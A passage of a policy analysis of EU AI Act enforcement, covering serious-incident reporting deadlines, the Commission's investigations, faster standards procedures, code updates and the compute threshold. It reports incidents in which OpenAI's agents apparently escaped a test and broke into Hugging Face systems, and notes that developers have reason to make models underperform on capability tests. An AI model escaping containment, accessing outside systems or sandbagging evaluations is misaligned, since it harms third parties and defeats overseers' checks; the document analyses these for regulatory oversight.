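Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under Commitment 9 of the code, the time limit depends on the harm:

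| Harm involving the model | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The time to report starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The first report must describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of the resolution.

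The European Commission has published a template for these reports. Filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

The reporting system worked at least in part for the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI did report. The RubyGems incident is harder to judge. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Soares describes this as a failure to submit a report that the Act required. The spokesperson's reported statement doesn't establish that, because OpenAI had to report the incident only if it was serious.

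The Act's definition of a serious incident is part of the problem. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition's list of harms, which matches three of the four rows in the table but omits cybersecurity breaches. The firm adds that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion.

The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents that companies must report, but its glossary gives priority to the Act's definition if the two conflict. A company could therefore argue that a breach is reportable only if it also caused one of the harms in the Act, such as serious damage to property. The AI Office could answer that the code merely lists such breaches as an example of those harms. Bastians and Herbosch consider the Hugging Face incident reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

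Euractiv infers from the three cases that OpenAI may interpret the duty narrowly, because it reported only what appears to be its most serious known incident. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is correct, its agents did little harm there and the company may have had nothing to report. If the researchers are right, however, the event was at least a near miss, which the code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

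Signatories don't have to report near misses on their own. They include data on them only if they report a serious incident and find a connected pattern. The AI Office can therefore miss small events that would have warned it of a larger one. The RubyGems incident came about two months before the Hugging Face one, and a report on it in May or June could have prompted questions about how OpenAI contained its agents.

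Vague wording causes more trouble in incident reporting than in the list of risks. A company and the AI Office can spend months discussing what "loss of control" means while they work on a framework. But with a five-day reporting deadline, the company has to decide alone whether a breach is serious, and it has every reason to hope that it isn't. There was also little foreign practice to copy. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025.

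A company also has to notice an incident before it can report it. The code's detailed duty to monitor a model begins when the model goes on the market. Commitment 9 requires signatories to track serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, but they only have to consider the monitoring methods that the code lists. Outsiders made the RubyGems case public more than three months after it happened. OpenAI may have known earlier, but if it did not, its monitoring during the test was too weak.

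### The Commission's response

The EU first reacted publicly on 31 July. Senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect two days later, on 2 August. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 55 already applied when the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened, but a company might argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct before 2 August. That argument would be weaker if the company still had not filed a required report, because the failure to report continues until it does.

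On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 recipients, according to Agence Europe coverage cited by Soares. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about Article 55, according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

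In early September the Commission also warned the industry to take incident reporting seriously. On 16 September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster and disclosed more cases of its models taking unexpected actions.

The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the individual cases, having found the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the investigation public on 14 October. According to Uuk, the Commission asked both companies for further information in November, including how many incidents had occurred and where the EU was affected.

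Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission might open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had not publicly decided whether any company had broken the rules. METR's time horizon doubles about every four months at the current pace, so the companies may already be testing considerably stronger agents.

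### Whether the existing rules were enough

In mid-September, when journalists asked about Anthropic's call for slower AI development, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, broadly agrees that the powers exist. He told Soares that the AI Office can obtain access to models, run its own evaluations, require mitigations and recall dangerous models from the market, but he thinks the office lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

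The staffing figures support the point about resources. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. In September, the New York Times counted about 40 people in the office's AI safety unit. When the code came out, the chairs of its safety chapter had called for 100 in that unit. The August requests alone went to more than 30 providers, so the AI Office has roughly one safety specialist for each provider.

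Others doubt that the powers would prevent a repeat. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restrictions one of the Act's strongest tools but points out that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. Market restrictions also do little about a model that was never on the market. Pandit suggests that regulators specify possible mitigations, such as restricting a model's internet access until the company has solved the safety problem.

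Verification is another gap. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims about evaluation results and the use of computing power. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell backed the letter. The RubyGems incident supports the groups' argument, because the AI Office had two conflicting accounts of the same event and would need technical records to choose between them.

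The Commission's claim is strongest for risk management, since the code clearly covers loss of control and the AI Office can investigate how companies prepared for it. The claim is much weaker for incidents before release, where even the Commission's legal authority is disputed.

### What new wording would fix

Some of the problems need only enforcement, while others need a change to the code or the Act.

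| Problem | Main remedy | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| No formal report on RubyGems | Enforcement: obtain the records and decide whether the incident was serious | AI Office |
| Incomplete voluntary documents | Enforcement: formal requests, then evaluations if needed | AI Office |
| Companies' claims are hard to check | Enforcement: more staff and technical capacity | Commission and the EU's budget authorities |
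| No explicit duty to keep tests away from outside systems | New wording in the code, with guidance in the meantime | AI Office, drafters and signatories |
| Near misses need no report of their own | New wording in the code | AI Office, drafters and signatories |
| The Act's definition of a serious incident omits cybersecurity breaches | Guidance now, a clearer definition later | AI Office, then the EU legislature |
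| The research exemption may cover tests before release | A court ruling or a change to the Act | Court of Justice or the EU legislature |

The AI Office should respond to the RubyGems incident with enforcement first. If it finds that OpenAI broke a clear duty, a longer code would not have helped much. If it finds that OpenAI could reasonably have read the duty as it did, the wording is at fault, and other companies can make the same choice until the AI Office explains what the duty requires. It could do that in guidance that uses the known incidents as examples of what to report.

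The code itself should be changed to close the containment gap. Signatories could commit to assessing the dangers of a test before they run it, isolating it from systems whose owners have not agreed to take part, and stopping it if the model gets out. Because this wording doesn't name a particular kind of sandbox, it should last longer than a list of technical measures. Companies would also have little reason to refuse, since they don't want their models to break into other companies' systems. But if the Act exempts tests before release, the AI Office could not fine a signatory for breaking this commitment.

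## Faster procedures for maintaining technical standards

Some standards in other fields change within months, and the standard for web pages can change within days. The EU can't copy their procedures unchanged, because a harmonised standard has legal effect only in the edition that the Commission has cited. But several of these procedures could speed up the work before citation, and one would reduce how much needs to be cited.

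### Continuous maintenance in the United States

ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, accredits the organisations that write US national standards. Its rules allow continuous maintenance, in which a standing committee considers proposed changes as they arrive instead of waiting for a scheduled review. ASHRAE, a society of heating and cooling engineers, uses this process for many building standards. According to ASHRAE's *Standards and Guidelines Under Continuous Maintenance*, anyone may propose a change at any time. By contrast, an outsider who wants to change an ISO standard usually has to persuade a national body or the committee first.

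ASHRAE's *Continuous Maintenance Procedures* and HFM Magazine's *Advocacy advisor*, a column for hospital engineers, describe the main steps:

1. Someone submits a form that marks the proposed change against the newest published version.
2. ASHRAE staff check the form and send it to the chair of the standing committee.
3. The committee usually asks a member or a small task force to draft a response, and then decides what to do.
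4. If the committee wants the change, it publishes a draft for public review.
5. After approval, ASHRAE issues a small change as an addendum. The committee can also revise the whole standard at once.

ASHRAE's public review is short. ACHR News' *Several ASHRAE Standards Addenda Open for Review* (2015) lists three addenda to BACnet, a standard for how building control systems exchange data, that were open for comment during the same 45 days. If a committee meets monthly and nobody objects, a small change could probably go from proposal to approval in about four months. An ISO committee would struggle to match this pace even with willing members, because it can issue only two amendments to a standard before it needs a new edition.

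The procedure still protects people who disagree. ANSI (2025) requires prompt consideration of all participants' written views and objections, and documented evidence of consensus. Some of the time saved comes from less administrative work. For example, the procedures of SPRI (2023), a roofing industry association, don't require a committee to file a new project notice for each revision of a standard registered for continuous maintenance.

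Continuous maintenance allows frequent changes but doesn't produce them. ASHRAE (2021) approved addendum "a" to the 2018 edition of its standard on energy efficiency in existing buildings in February 2021, more than two years after that edition. A committee for AI tests would need a duty to look for obsolete ones, because outsiders may not propose changes when they are needed.

### The HTML living standard

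The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) used to publish HTML, the language for writing web pages, in finished editions, and almost 15 years passed between HTML 4.01 in 1999 and HTML5 in 2014. Browser makers could not wait that long, so they developed a "living standard" through a separate group, WHATWG. It is a single online text without version numbers, and editors change it whenever a proposal is ready. In 2019, W3C agreed to treat WHATWG's text as the authoritative one.

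Anyone can publicly propose a change or object to one. Before an editor adds a feature, at least two browser makers normally have to support it, and no other browser maker may strongly object. The change also needs automated tests, and someone has to report a bug to each browser maker whose product fails the tests. A steering group made up of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla settles disputes that the editors can't.

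A small correction to a WHATWG standard can appear online the day an editor accepts it. WHATWG keeps a permanent copy of the text after every change, so readers can check what the standard required on a given day. It also publishes a dated snapshot every six months, mainly so that companies know which text their patent commitments cover.

The two-supporter rule would be risky for AI testing. Browser makers gain when pages work in every browser, so they have good reasons to support accurate rules. An AI developer may gain from an easy test, and if two developers had to support each change, the companies being tested could block a harder test. A better rule would require two independent evaluators to run the new test and get similar results. The test tasks would also have to stay out of the public text, because developers could train on them.

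### Standards kept as databases

ISO and IEC also have a quicker procedure for standards that consist of many separate entries. IEC 60417, for example, is a collection of graphical symbols for equipment, such as the one on a standby button. IEC keeps the symbols in a database, each with its own number, date and status, so a committee can replace one symbol without publishing a new edition of the rest.

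A change starts with a request for a particular entry. A maintenance team prepares the change, and a validation team, whose members the national committees appoint, evaluates it and votes on their behalf. If the change is too controversial or too large for this procedure, all the national committees vote. Most of the time saved comes from having a permanent group ready to vote.

A maintenance agency can act quickly when the question is narrow. South Sudan became independent on 9 July 2011, and the agency for ISO 3166, the standard for country codes, gave it the code SS in August. The agency takes country names from the United Nations, so it didn't have to decide whether South Sudan was a country. The maintainers of a list of AI tests would have no equally simple outside source and would argue about whether a test works.

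Vocabulary is the most obvious use for a database in AI standards. IEC already publishes its electrical vocabulary as an online database, Electropedia. If SC 42 had kept the terms in ISO/IEC 22989 the same way, it could have added an entry for "foundation model" while experts were still debating other terms. The current amendment instead puts all the new terms in one document.

Some users can need a long time to adopt an entry even when it is approved quickly. RAPS's *Commission gives medtech companies 5 years to adapt to symbols standard* reports that the European Commission allowed a five-year transition for a standard on medical device symbols. Manufacturers have to change labels and internal processes, whereas an evaluator can load a new set of tasks in days.

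### A stable core and a separate list

Cryptography has a similar problem to AI testing, because an encryption method can be safe for years and then fail when someone finds a new attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore separates the rules for products from the list of algorithms those products may use.

In May 2001 NIST issued FIPS 140-2, a standard for products that encrypt government data. The main text covered subjects such as physical protection, key management and testing, and a separate annex listed the approved algorithms. Six months later NIST published a new encryption standard, AES, and could add it to the annex without rewriting the main text. NIST didn't replace the main text until March 2019, almost 18 years after publishing it. The replacement, FIPS 140-3, also keeps its algorithm lists in separate documents.

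An algorithm is harder to remove than to add because products already use it. NIST announced in 2017 that it planned to retire Triple DES, an old encryption method, but allowed its use for encrypting new data until the end of 2023. The lists therefore give each algorithm a status and, where necessary, an end date.

The list can also cause harm if the organisation that controls it makes a bad choice. In September 2013, press reports suggested that the US National Security Agency had built a weakness into a random number generator that NIST had approved. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator, but it did not publish a revised document without it until June 2015. An AI test list should let its maintainers suspend a compromised test immediately and settle the details afterwards.

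An AI testing standard could have three parts:

| Part | Contents | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Duties to test before release, draw out a model's full capabilities, use independent evaluators and keep records; criteria for adding and removing tests | Every few years |
| Public list | Accepted tests for each risk, with version, minimum settings, status and dates | Every three months |
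| Closed task sets | The tasks themselves, held by evaluators | When tasks leak or become too easy |

An entry for cyber offence might name version 4 of an agent test, require at least five attempts at each task, and set a start date of 1 April 2027. The core could require maintainers to replace a test once the two newest leading models pass more than 90% of its tasks. Developers would then know in advance why a test might be replaced, and maintainers would find it harder to keep a familiar test for convenience.

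If the maintainers spend one month preparing each list and start the next round two months after publication, the revision lag is 2 × 1 + 2 = 4 months, or one doubling at the current pace. The core can have a far longer lag without much harm.

### Legal effect in the EU

The four designs give different people control over a change:

| Design | Who decides | Who can object | How users know which version applies |
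|---|---|---|---|
| ASHRAE standards | Standing committee, then ASHRAE and ANSI | Anyone, during public review | Year of the edition and dated addenda |
| HTML | Editors, with a steering group for disputes | Anyone, but browser makers have most influence | Today's online text, or a dated snapshot |
| IEC symbols | Team appointed by national committees | Mainly national committees | Date and status of each symbol |
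| Cryptographic algorithms | NIST | Anyone can comment, but nobody outside votes | Status and final date of each algorithm |

An ASHRAE addendum would be the easiest to fit into the European system, because it is a finished, dated text that the Commission could assess. A living standard would be the hardest, because the Commission can't assess a text that may change again next week. A citation that automatically followed every change would have the same problem as an undated reference. The Commission could cite a dated snapshot instead, but W3C took a year to endorse WHATWG's snapshot of January 2020. With a new snapshot every six months, a text that takes a year to approve is two versions out of date by the time it is approved.

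For a standard with a core and a list, one of the Commission's two practical options is to cite only the core. A provider would then get a presumption of conformity for its testing process but would have to justify its choice of tests separately. The list would be good evidence of the state of the art but would have no legal effect of its own, so maintainers could update it as often as they liked.

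The other option is to cite each dated list. Suppose the Commission takes three months to cite each list, as it did for EN 18286, and maintainers publish a list every three months after one month's work. A list based on evidence from January would come out in February, gain legal effect in May and be replaced in August. By then the evidence would be seven months old, a little less than two doublings. A seven-month lag would be excellent for a harmonised standard, but the Commission would have to complete four assessments a year and do without long transition periods. CEN and CENELEC would also need a new procedure for lists, because their usual public enquiry alone lasts 12 weeks.

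Citing only the core is the better starting point. It needs no new procedure, and a mistake in the list wouldn't give providers legal protection for a useless test. The Commission could begin citing lists later if providers found it too hard to defend their choices.

### NIST's zero drafts

A committee can also save time by starting with a complete text, which NIST calls a "zero draft". According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST collects views on an urgent subject, writes a thorough preliminary draft, takes further comments and then plans to submit the result to a standards organisation, whose members can change or reject it.

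In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines, says the project is needed because some standards are wanted as soon as possible and the work needs expertise from many more kinds of people. A company that can't afford years of committee meetings may still be able to email comments on a draft.

NIST announced the pilot project in March 2025 and chose to cover AI testing and the documentation of AI models and datasets. It published the first public draft, on documentation, in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September for a revision that could be the final one. For the testing draft, NIST has released a detailed outline.

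The first draft therefore took about 16 months from the start of the project, or four doublings at the current pace. NIST spent part of that time choosing subjects and setting up the pilot, so later drafts should be quicker. But a zero draft shortens the committee's work more than the whole process. A three-year ISO project spends 30 months outside ballots. If a complete first text halved that time, the project would take 21 months, but with NIST's 16 months added, the total would still be about three years.

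NIST could save more time by submitting a finished draft as a publicly available specification, which needs only one ballot. JTC 21 could also use the text in Europe, but the result would still need enquiry and citation.

Other countries may be wary of a first draft from the US government. In a March 2026 update, NIST (2026) says that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) aims to shape the international environment to support the adoption of American AI. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, not CAISI, runs the zero drafts, and an international committee would still vote on the text. But the first draft often settles a standard's structure, so European experts would benefit from commenting before NIST submits it.

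NIST's work on AI agents appears to be at an earlier stage. Its slide deck *The International AI Standards Landscape* (March 2026) advertises an April webinar on "measurement probes" for building traceability into systems of agents. A traceability standard could help investigators establish what an agent did, which was the main difficulty in the RubyGems dispute. But research on how to measure something usually comes well before a standard that requires measuring it.

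### The reform of the EU standardisation regulation

The European Commission wants to replace Regulation 1025/2012, the law behind the system of requests and citations. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an analysis for the open-source policy group OpenForum Europe, lists the regulation's weaknesses, including doubts about the legal status of harmonised standards and poor adaptation to fast-moving technologies, particularly software.

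The Commission published its proposal on 6 October 2026. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the changes that bear most on speed:

- The Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests.
- Interim documents could support conformity while a full standard is still in development.
- The Commission could make more use of technical specifications written elsewhere, under certain conditions.
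- Other standards organisations could contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised.

The Commission estimates that together these measures would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Four years is still too slow for AI tests, and EN 18286 already took less time than that. Interim documents could make a much bigger difference. If JTC 21 could publish a short specification on testing AI agents and the Commission could cite it, providers might get legal certainty years before a full standard was ready. The same route might work for a dated list of tests. The benefit depends largely on whether "support conformity" comes to mean a full presumption of conformity, and on whether the final law makes that presumption available under the AI Act.

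Opening the system to other organisations could also help. The Commission could ask a body with experience of testing models to write a specification, instead of waiting for JTC 21 to finish its current projects. A Greek version of the OpenForum Europe analysis, ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), adds that many of the most important software standards already come from organisations without formal EU recognition. But it argues that common specifications should remain a last resort, and warns that a separate EU proposal would give them a different procedure.

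The new organisations would have to publish a list of everyone who helps develop each standard, as would CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the EU's third recognised standards body. These lists would provide some of the transparency that the European Ombudsman requested in November for AI standards.

ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, wants standards on time but insists that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency (CEN-CENELEC, *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*). It also wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking that standards comply with EU law and fundamental rights, and to replace outside consultants with a permanent assessment team. Such a team could also assess revised standards faster, because its members would already know the earlier editions.

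By early December 2026 the proposal was still at the start of the legislative process. The Swedish government sent it out for national consultation on 6 November, in Regeringskansliet's *Remiss av Förslag till Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning om europeisk standardisering* (2026). The Dutch government's assessment of 16 November, 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), says the Competitiveness Council, where industry ministers meet, will handle the proposal. Those ministers debated industrial policy, public procurement, the single market and better regulation on 3 December, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026).

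The Parliament and the Council of member states both have to agree on the text of the new regulation. They passed the July 2026 amendment of the AI Act about eight months after the Commission proposed it, but they were hurrying to meet a deadline. At that speed, the new regulation would be ready in June 2027, but it will probably take longer. The first round of AI standards will therefore fall mostly under the old rules, though the second could benefit from the new ones.

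### Frequent change and small firms

Frequent change can favour large companies, which can pay people to follow it. ASHRAE (2025) scheduled a three-hour online meeting every month from January to May 2025 for its committee on refrigeration safety. At that rate, attending one committee's meetings takes 36 hours a year, not counting time to read the drafts. If each of JTC 21's 35 projects in development held meetings as long and as often, attending them all would take 1,260 hours a year, or about three quarters of a full-time job. A recruitment software company with ten employees can't spare someone for that.

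Small firms have raised related concerns about the EU reform. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), the business groups SBS, SMEunited and EBC warn that free access to standards will create costs somewhere in the system. They say these costs must not reduce funding for small firms' experts on committees. They also fear fragmentation if the Commission relies too much on common specifications and newly designated organisations. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, welcomes the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation of small firms.

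But slow standards are expensive for small firms too. Without a cited standard, a company has to work out how to meet the law and may need lawyers and consultants to defend the result. SMEunited's president, Davide Galli, says that citing technical specifications could give small firms a presumption of conformity sooner. Small firms also find it hard to follow a three-year drafting project, so they don't have an equal say under a slow procedure either.

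Maintainers can reduce the burden without giving up speed. They could publish changes on four fixed dates a year, except for emergency suspensions, and attach a one-page summary of what each provider has to do. A machine-readable list would let evaluation software load new settings automatically. Public funding could pay for a few experts to follow the committees on behalf of many small firms, which is cheaper than each firm sending someone.

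The objection also matters less for some rules than for others. Tests for systemic risk apply to the few companies that train the most capable models, and most of them can afford to follow a quarterly list. Providers of high-risk systems are far more numerous and often small, but their standards consist largely of process duties, so few of their rules would need to be on a frequently updated list.

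## Proposals for faster updates to codes and legal thresholds

The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's Safety and Security chapter expected it to become outdated, and while still drafting it they proposed a way to update it. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing and adapting the code. The chairs repeated the main points in a statement on 10 July 2025, the day the Commission published the final text. The Future of Life Institute reproduces that statement alongside the chapter.

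### What the chairs proposed

The chairs wanted regular reviews and updates, for example every two years, so providers would know when to expect changes. Independent experts and other stakeholders would contribute, but the reviews would not have to be as thorough as the nine months of drafting that had just ended. Between reviews, the AI Office would keep publishing guidance on how to comply in light of new developments. The chairs also wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately in "very rare and exceptional cases".

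The regular reviews alone would not keep test methods current. Even if each revision took only three months and started two years after the last one came out, the revision lag would be 2 × 3 + 24 = 30 months, or 7.5 doublings at the current pace. The proposal therefore relies on guidance for most of the changes that new models require.

People who disagreed about the rest of the draft liked the idea of updating it. The trade association techUK (2025) read the appendix as an acknowledgement that the code would have to change with the technology. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the draft mostly consolidated companies' existing practices and promises, and hoped that regular and emergency updates would strengthen it over time.

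The AI platform Hugging Face also called regular updates essential, but wanted a narrower code to start with. Its *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment on the third draft, argued that updates would let developers concentrate on immediate risks instead of guessing what models would be like years later. The company said loss of control, as the draft defined it, was closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. It suggested moving this risk, along with harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, to a secondary list at least until the next review in two years.

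Sixteen months after that comment, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. If the drafters had followed the suggestion, loss of control would still have been on the secondary list, and the review would have been a year away. A short list with frequent updates works only if someone can add a risk before it causes harm, and updating it every two years is too slow for that.

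The Commission adopted the two-year interval, and the AI Office has been publishing guidance since 2025. The Commission does not appear to have adopted the emergency procedure. The chairs had also asked it to present a complete updating mechanism with the code, but it did not.

The chairs also worried that nobody at the AI Office had the job of tracking the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the office. Staff were good but few, and urgent deadlines took up their time, so the chairs proposed a technical foresight unit. The stocktaking that the AI Office presented in November 2026 covers some of the same ground, though an occasional presentation does less than a permanent team that can identify which clause has stopped working.

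### How an emergency update could bind a company

Suppose that in March 2027 researchers publish a simple way to remove the safeguards from every leading model. Within a week, the AI Office issues an emergency update telling signatories to switch off the affected feature until they have fixed it. The update would not bind any of them, because a signature covers only the text that the company signed.

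One solution is a clause in the next version of the code in which signatories could agree in advance to accept emergency updates on specified subjects for a limited time. The present chapter already has a weak form of this in its recital on AI Office guidance. But a company that disliked an emergency update could withdraw from the code, and one that never signed would be unaffected.

For those companies, the AI Office would have to rely on the Act. It could publish guidance the same day, saying that a provider that leaves a known weakness unfixed is not mitigating systemic risk as Article 55 requires. Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to add safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious concern about systemic risk. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine whether or not it has signed the code. But as with a refused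 update to the code, the Commission would need a separate case against each company, which is slow if ten models have the same weakness.

A general rule with immediate effect would need a change to the law, but EU law has a model for this. Regulation 182/2011, which governs how the Commission adopts implementing acts, allows an urgent act to apply at once if the underlying law provides for it. The Commission must then put the act before a committee of member states within 14 days, and it normally lapses within six months. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 refers only to the ordinary procedure, in which the committee votes first.

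Companies would object that they cannot plan a release if the rules can change overnight. The objection has merit because legal certainty, a general principle of EU law, requires that people can find out their obligations before they are penalised. An emergency rule could meet most of this objection if it applied only to conduct after its publication, named the specific danger and expired automatically. A six-month limit would give the AI Office time to replace the rule with an ordinary amendment to one appendix of the code.

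Emergency procedures could also become the normal way to legislate. The chairs' statement does not define the rare cases it mentions. A usable definition might require either a serious incident or a test result that independent evaluators have reproduced, plus a finding that the existing text does not cover the danger. The Hugging Face breach might have qualified, because the code has no explicit duty to keep cyberattack tests away from other people's systems.

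### The compute threshold as an example

The Act presumes systemic risk above a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, which is as hard to keep current as the code even though it is a single number. Bertuzzi (2026) writes in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the figure reflects the technology of 2023 and that observers expected tens of models to pass it in the months after April 2026.

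As companies buy more computing power, ordinary models pass the threshold and it covers too many. It also misses models it should cover, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If training became three times as efficient every year, a capability that took 10^25 operations in late 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^23 in late 2026, one twenty-seventh of the threshold. Raising the threshold helps with the first problem but makes the second worse.

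The chairs were mainly concerned that the threshold would cover too many models. They had written the safety chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts with 90% confidence that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Even at 10^26, the threshold in California's SB 53, the range is 45 to 148, so raising the threshold tenfold would not keep the number close to what the chairs had assumed for long.

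#### How the Commission can change the number

The threshold is in the Act itself, but the Commission can change it by delegated act, a measure that amends non-essential parts of an EU law. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* says the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art", given developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators.

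The procedure, set out in Article 97, has these steps:

1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts from the member states. It normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. It adopts the act and sends it to the Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Either of them can reject the act within three months, and either can extend this period by another three. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members to reject, and the Council a qualified majority. Neither can edit the text.
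4. If neither objects, the Commission publishes the act and it enters into force. This can happen sooner if both say early that they won't object.

If the Commission published a draft on 1 February 2027 and adopted it on 1 April, the three-month objection period would end on 1 July, or on 1 October with the extension. That is five to eight months from the first public draft, or between one and two doublings. This is not much faster than the July 2026 amendment of the Act, which took about eight months from the Commission's proposal. A delegated act is still much easier to pass, because the Parliament and the Council can let it through without objecting instead of negotiating a text.

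Some EU laws let an urgent delegated act apply immediately, subject to a later objection. Article 97 contained no such option when the Act was adopted. The power to adopt delegated acts lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can revoke the power at any time.

According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have changed the threshold.

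The same internal note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. These probably include Annex XIII, which the Commission uses to decide whether a model below the threshold should still be classified as posing systemic risk. It lists factors such as capabilities, the size and quality of the training data and the number of users. This order of priorities is unfortunate because the criteria are the Act's main protection against models that need less computation. If the Commission raised the threshold before updating the criteria, a dangerous model might fall outside both for a while.

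#### Relative and capability-based thresholds

A relative threshold would update automatically. For example, the law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used for the largest training run to date. If that run used 6 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 6 × 10^25. Kumar and Manning estimate that such a rule would capture a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. The count stays fairly steady because the threshold rises as the largest training run grows.

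It also fits the Act's definitions, which tie systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon in 2027 can still do so in 2029, when it may be far below the frontier. A relative rule would release its provider from the duties just as cheaper copies were spreading. The law could instead keep a model in the category once it has entered, unless the provider shows that the risk has gone. Dangerous small models would still need a decision under Annex XIII.

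Hugging Face disputed the estimate of 5 to 15 companies for a related reason. It saw more and more small teams reaching state-of-the-art performance by building on openly available work. A rule based only on training computation may miss these teams, or may cover them even though they have no practical way to run the required tests.

A threshold tied to the largest training run would also create legal uncertainty. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it. They often know their own training plans months ahead but not their competitors', so they couldn't predict where the threshold would be. The Commission could solve this by publishing a fixed figure once a year, calculated by a formula from the largest run it knows of. Developers could then plan around that figure, though it would be up to a year old.

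It is less clear whether the Commission could introduce the formula by delegated act. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the legislature must define the aims, content, scope and duration of any delegation and keep the essential elements of the law for itself. Article 51 allows the Commission to amend the thresholds, and replacing a number with a formula is arguably an amendment, but a provider could argue that the formula changes the kind of test the legislature chose. The Commission would be safest with a formula that left it nothing to decide each year.

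The chairs also asked for thresholds based on capabilities. Article 51 already partly provides for these, since a model can qualify if appropriate technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities. A capability threshold measures danger more directly than a computation threshold does. But benchmark scores become outdated even faster than computing figures, as METR's tasks did in ten months, and a developer would have a reason to make its model perform badly on the decisive test. Capability can also be measured reliably only after training, when much of the money has been spent.

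For those reasons, capability works better as a second step than as a replacement for the computation threshold. Computation could determine which developers must notify and test, and the test results could determine who has the full set of duties. The Act contains a rough version of this, because a provider above the threshold may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The chairs wanted the Commission to make that procedure fast and reliable. If it took two weeks instead of several months, a threshold that covers too many models would do much less harm, and the Commission could leave it unchanged for longer. The chairs also suggested that the Commission announce that its enforcement will focus on risks specific to the frontier, which would not require a delegated act.

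### Reviews with dates in the law

Another way to keep a text current is to write review dates into the statute. The table compares the main examples, using the AI Act as adopted in 2024 and SB 53 as signed in September 2025.

| Provision | Subject | Interval | Who can make the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 112, AI Act | List of prohibited practices | Every year | Parliament and Council |
| Article 112, AI Act | List of high-risk uses in Annex III | Every year | Commission within limits, otherwise Parliament and Council |
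| Article 112, AI Act | The Act as a whole | By 2 August 2029, then every four years | Parliament and Council |
| Article 51, AI Act | Compute threshold | When necessary | Commission, by delegated act |
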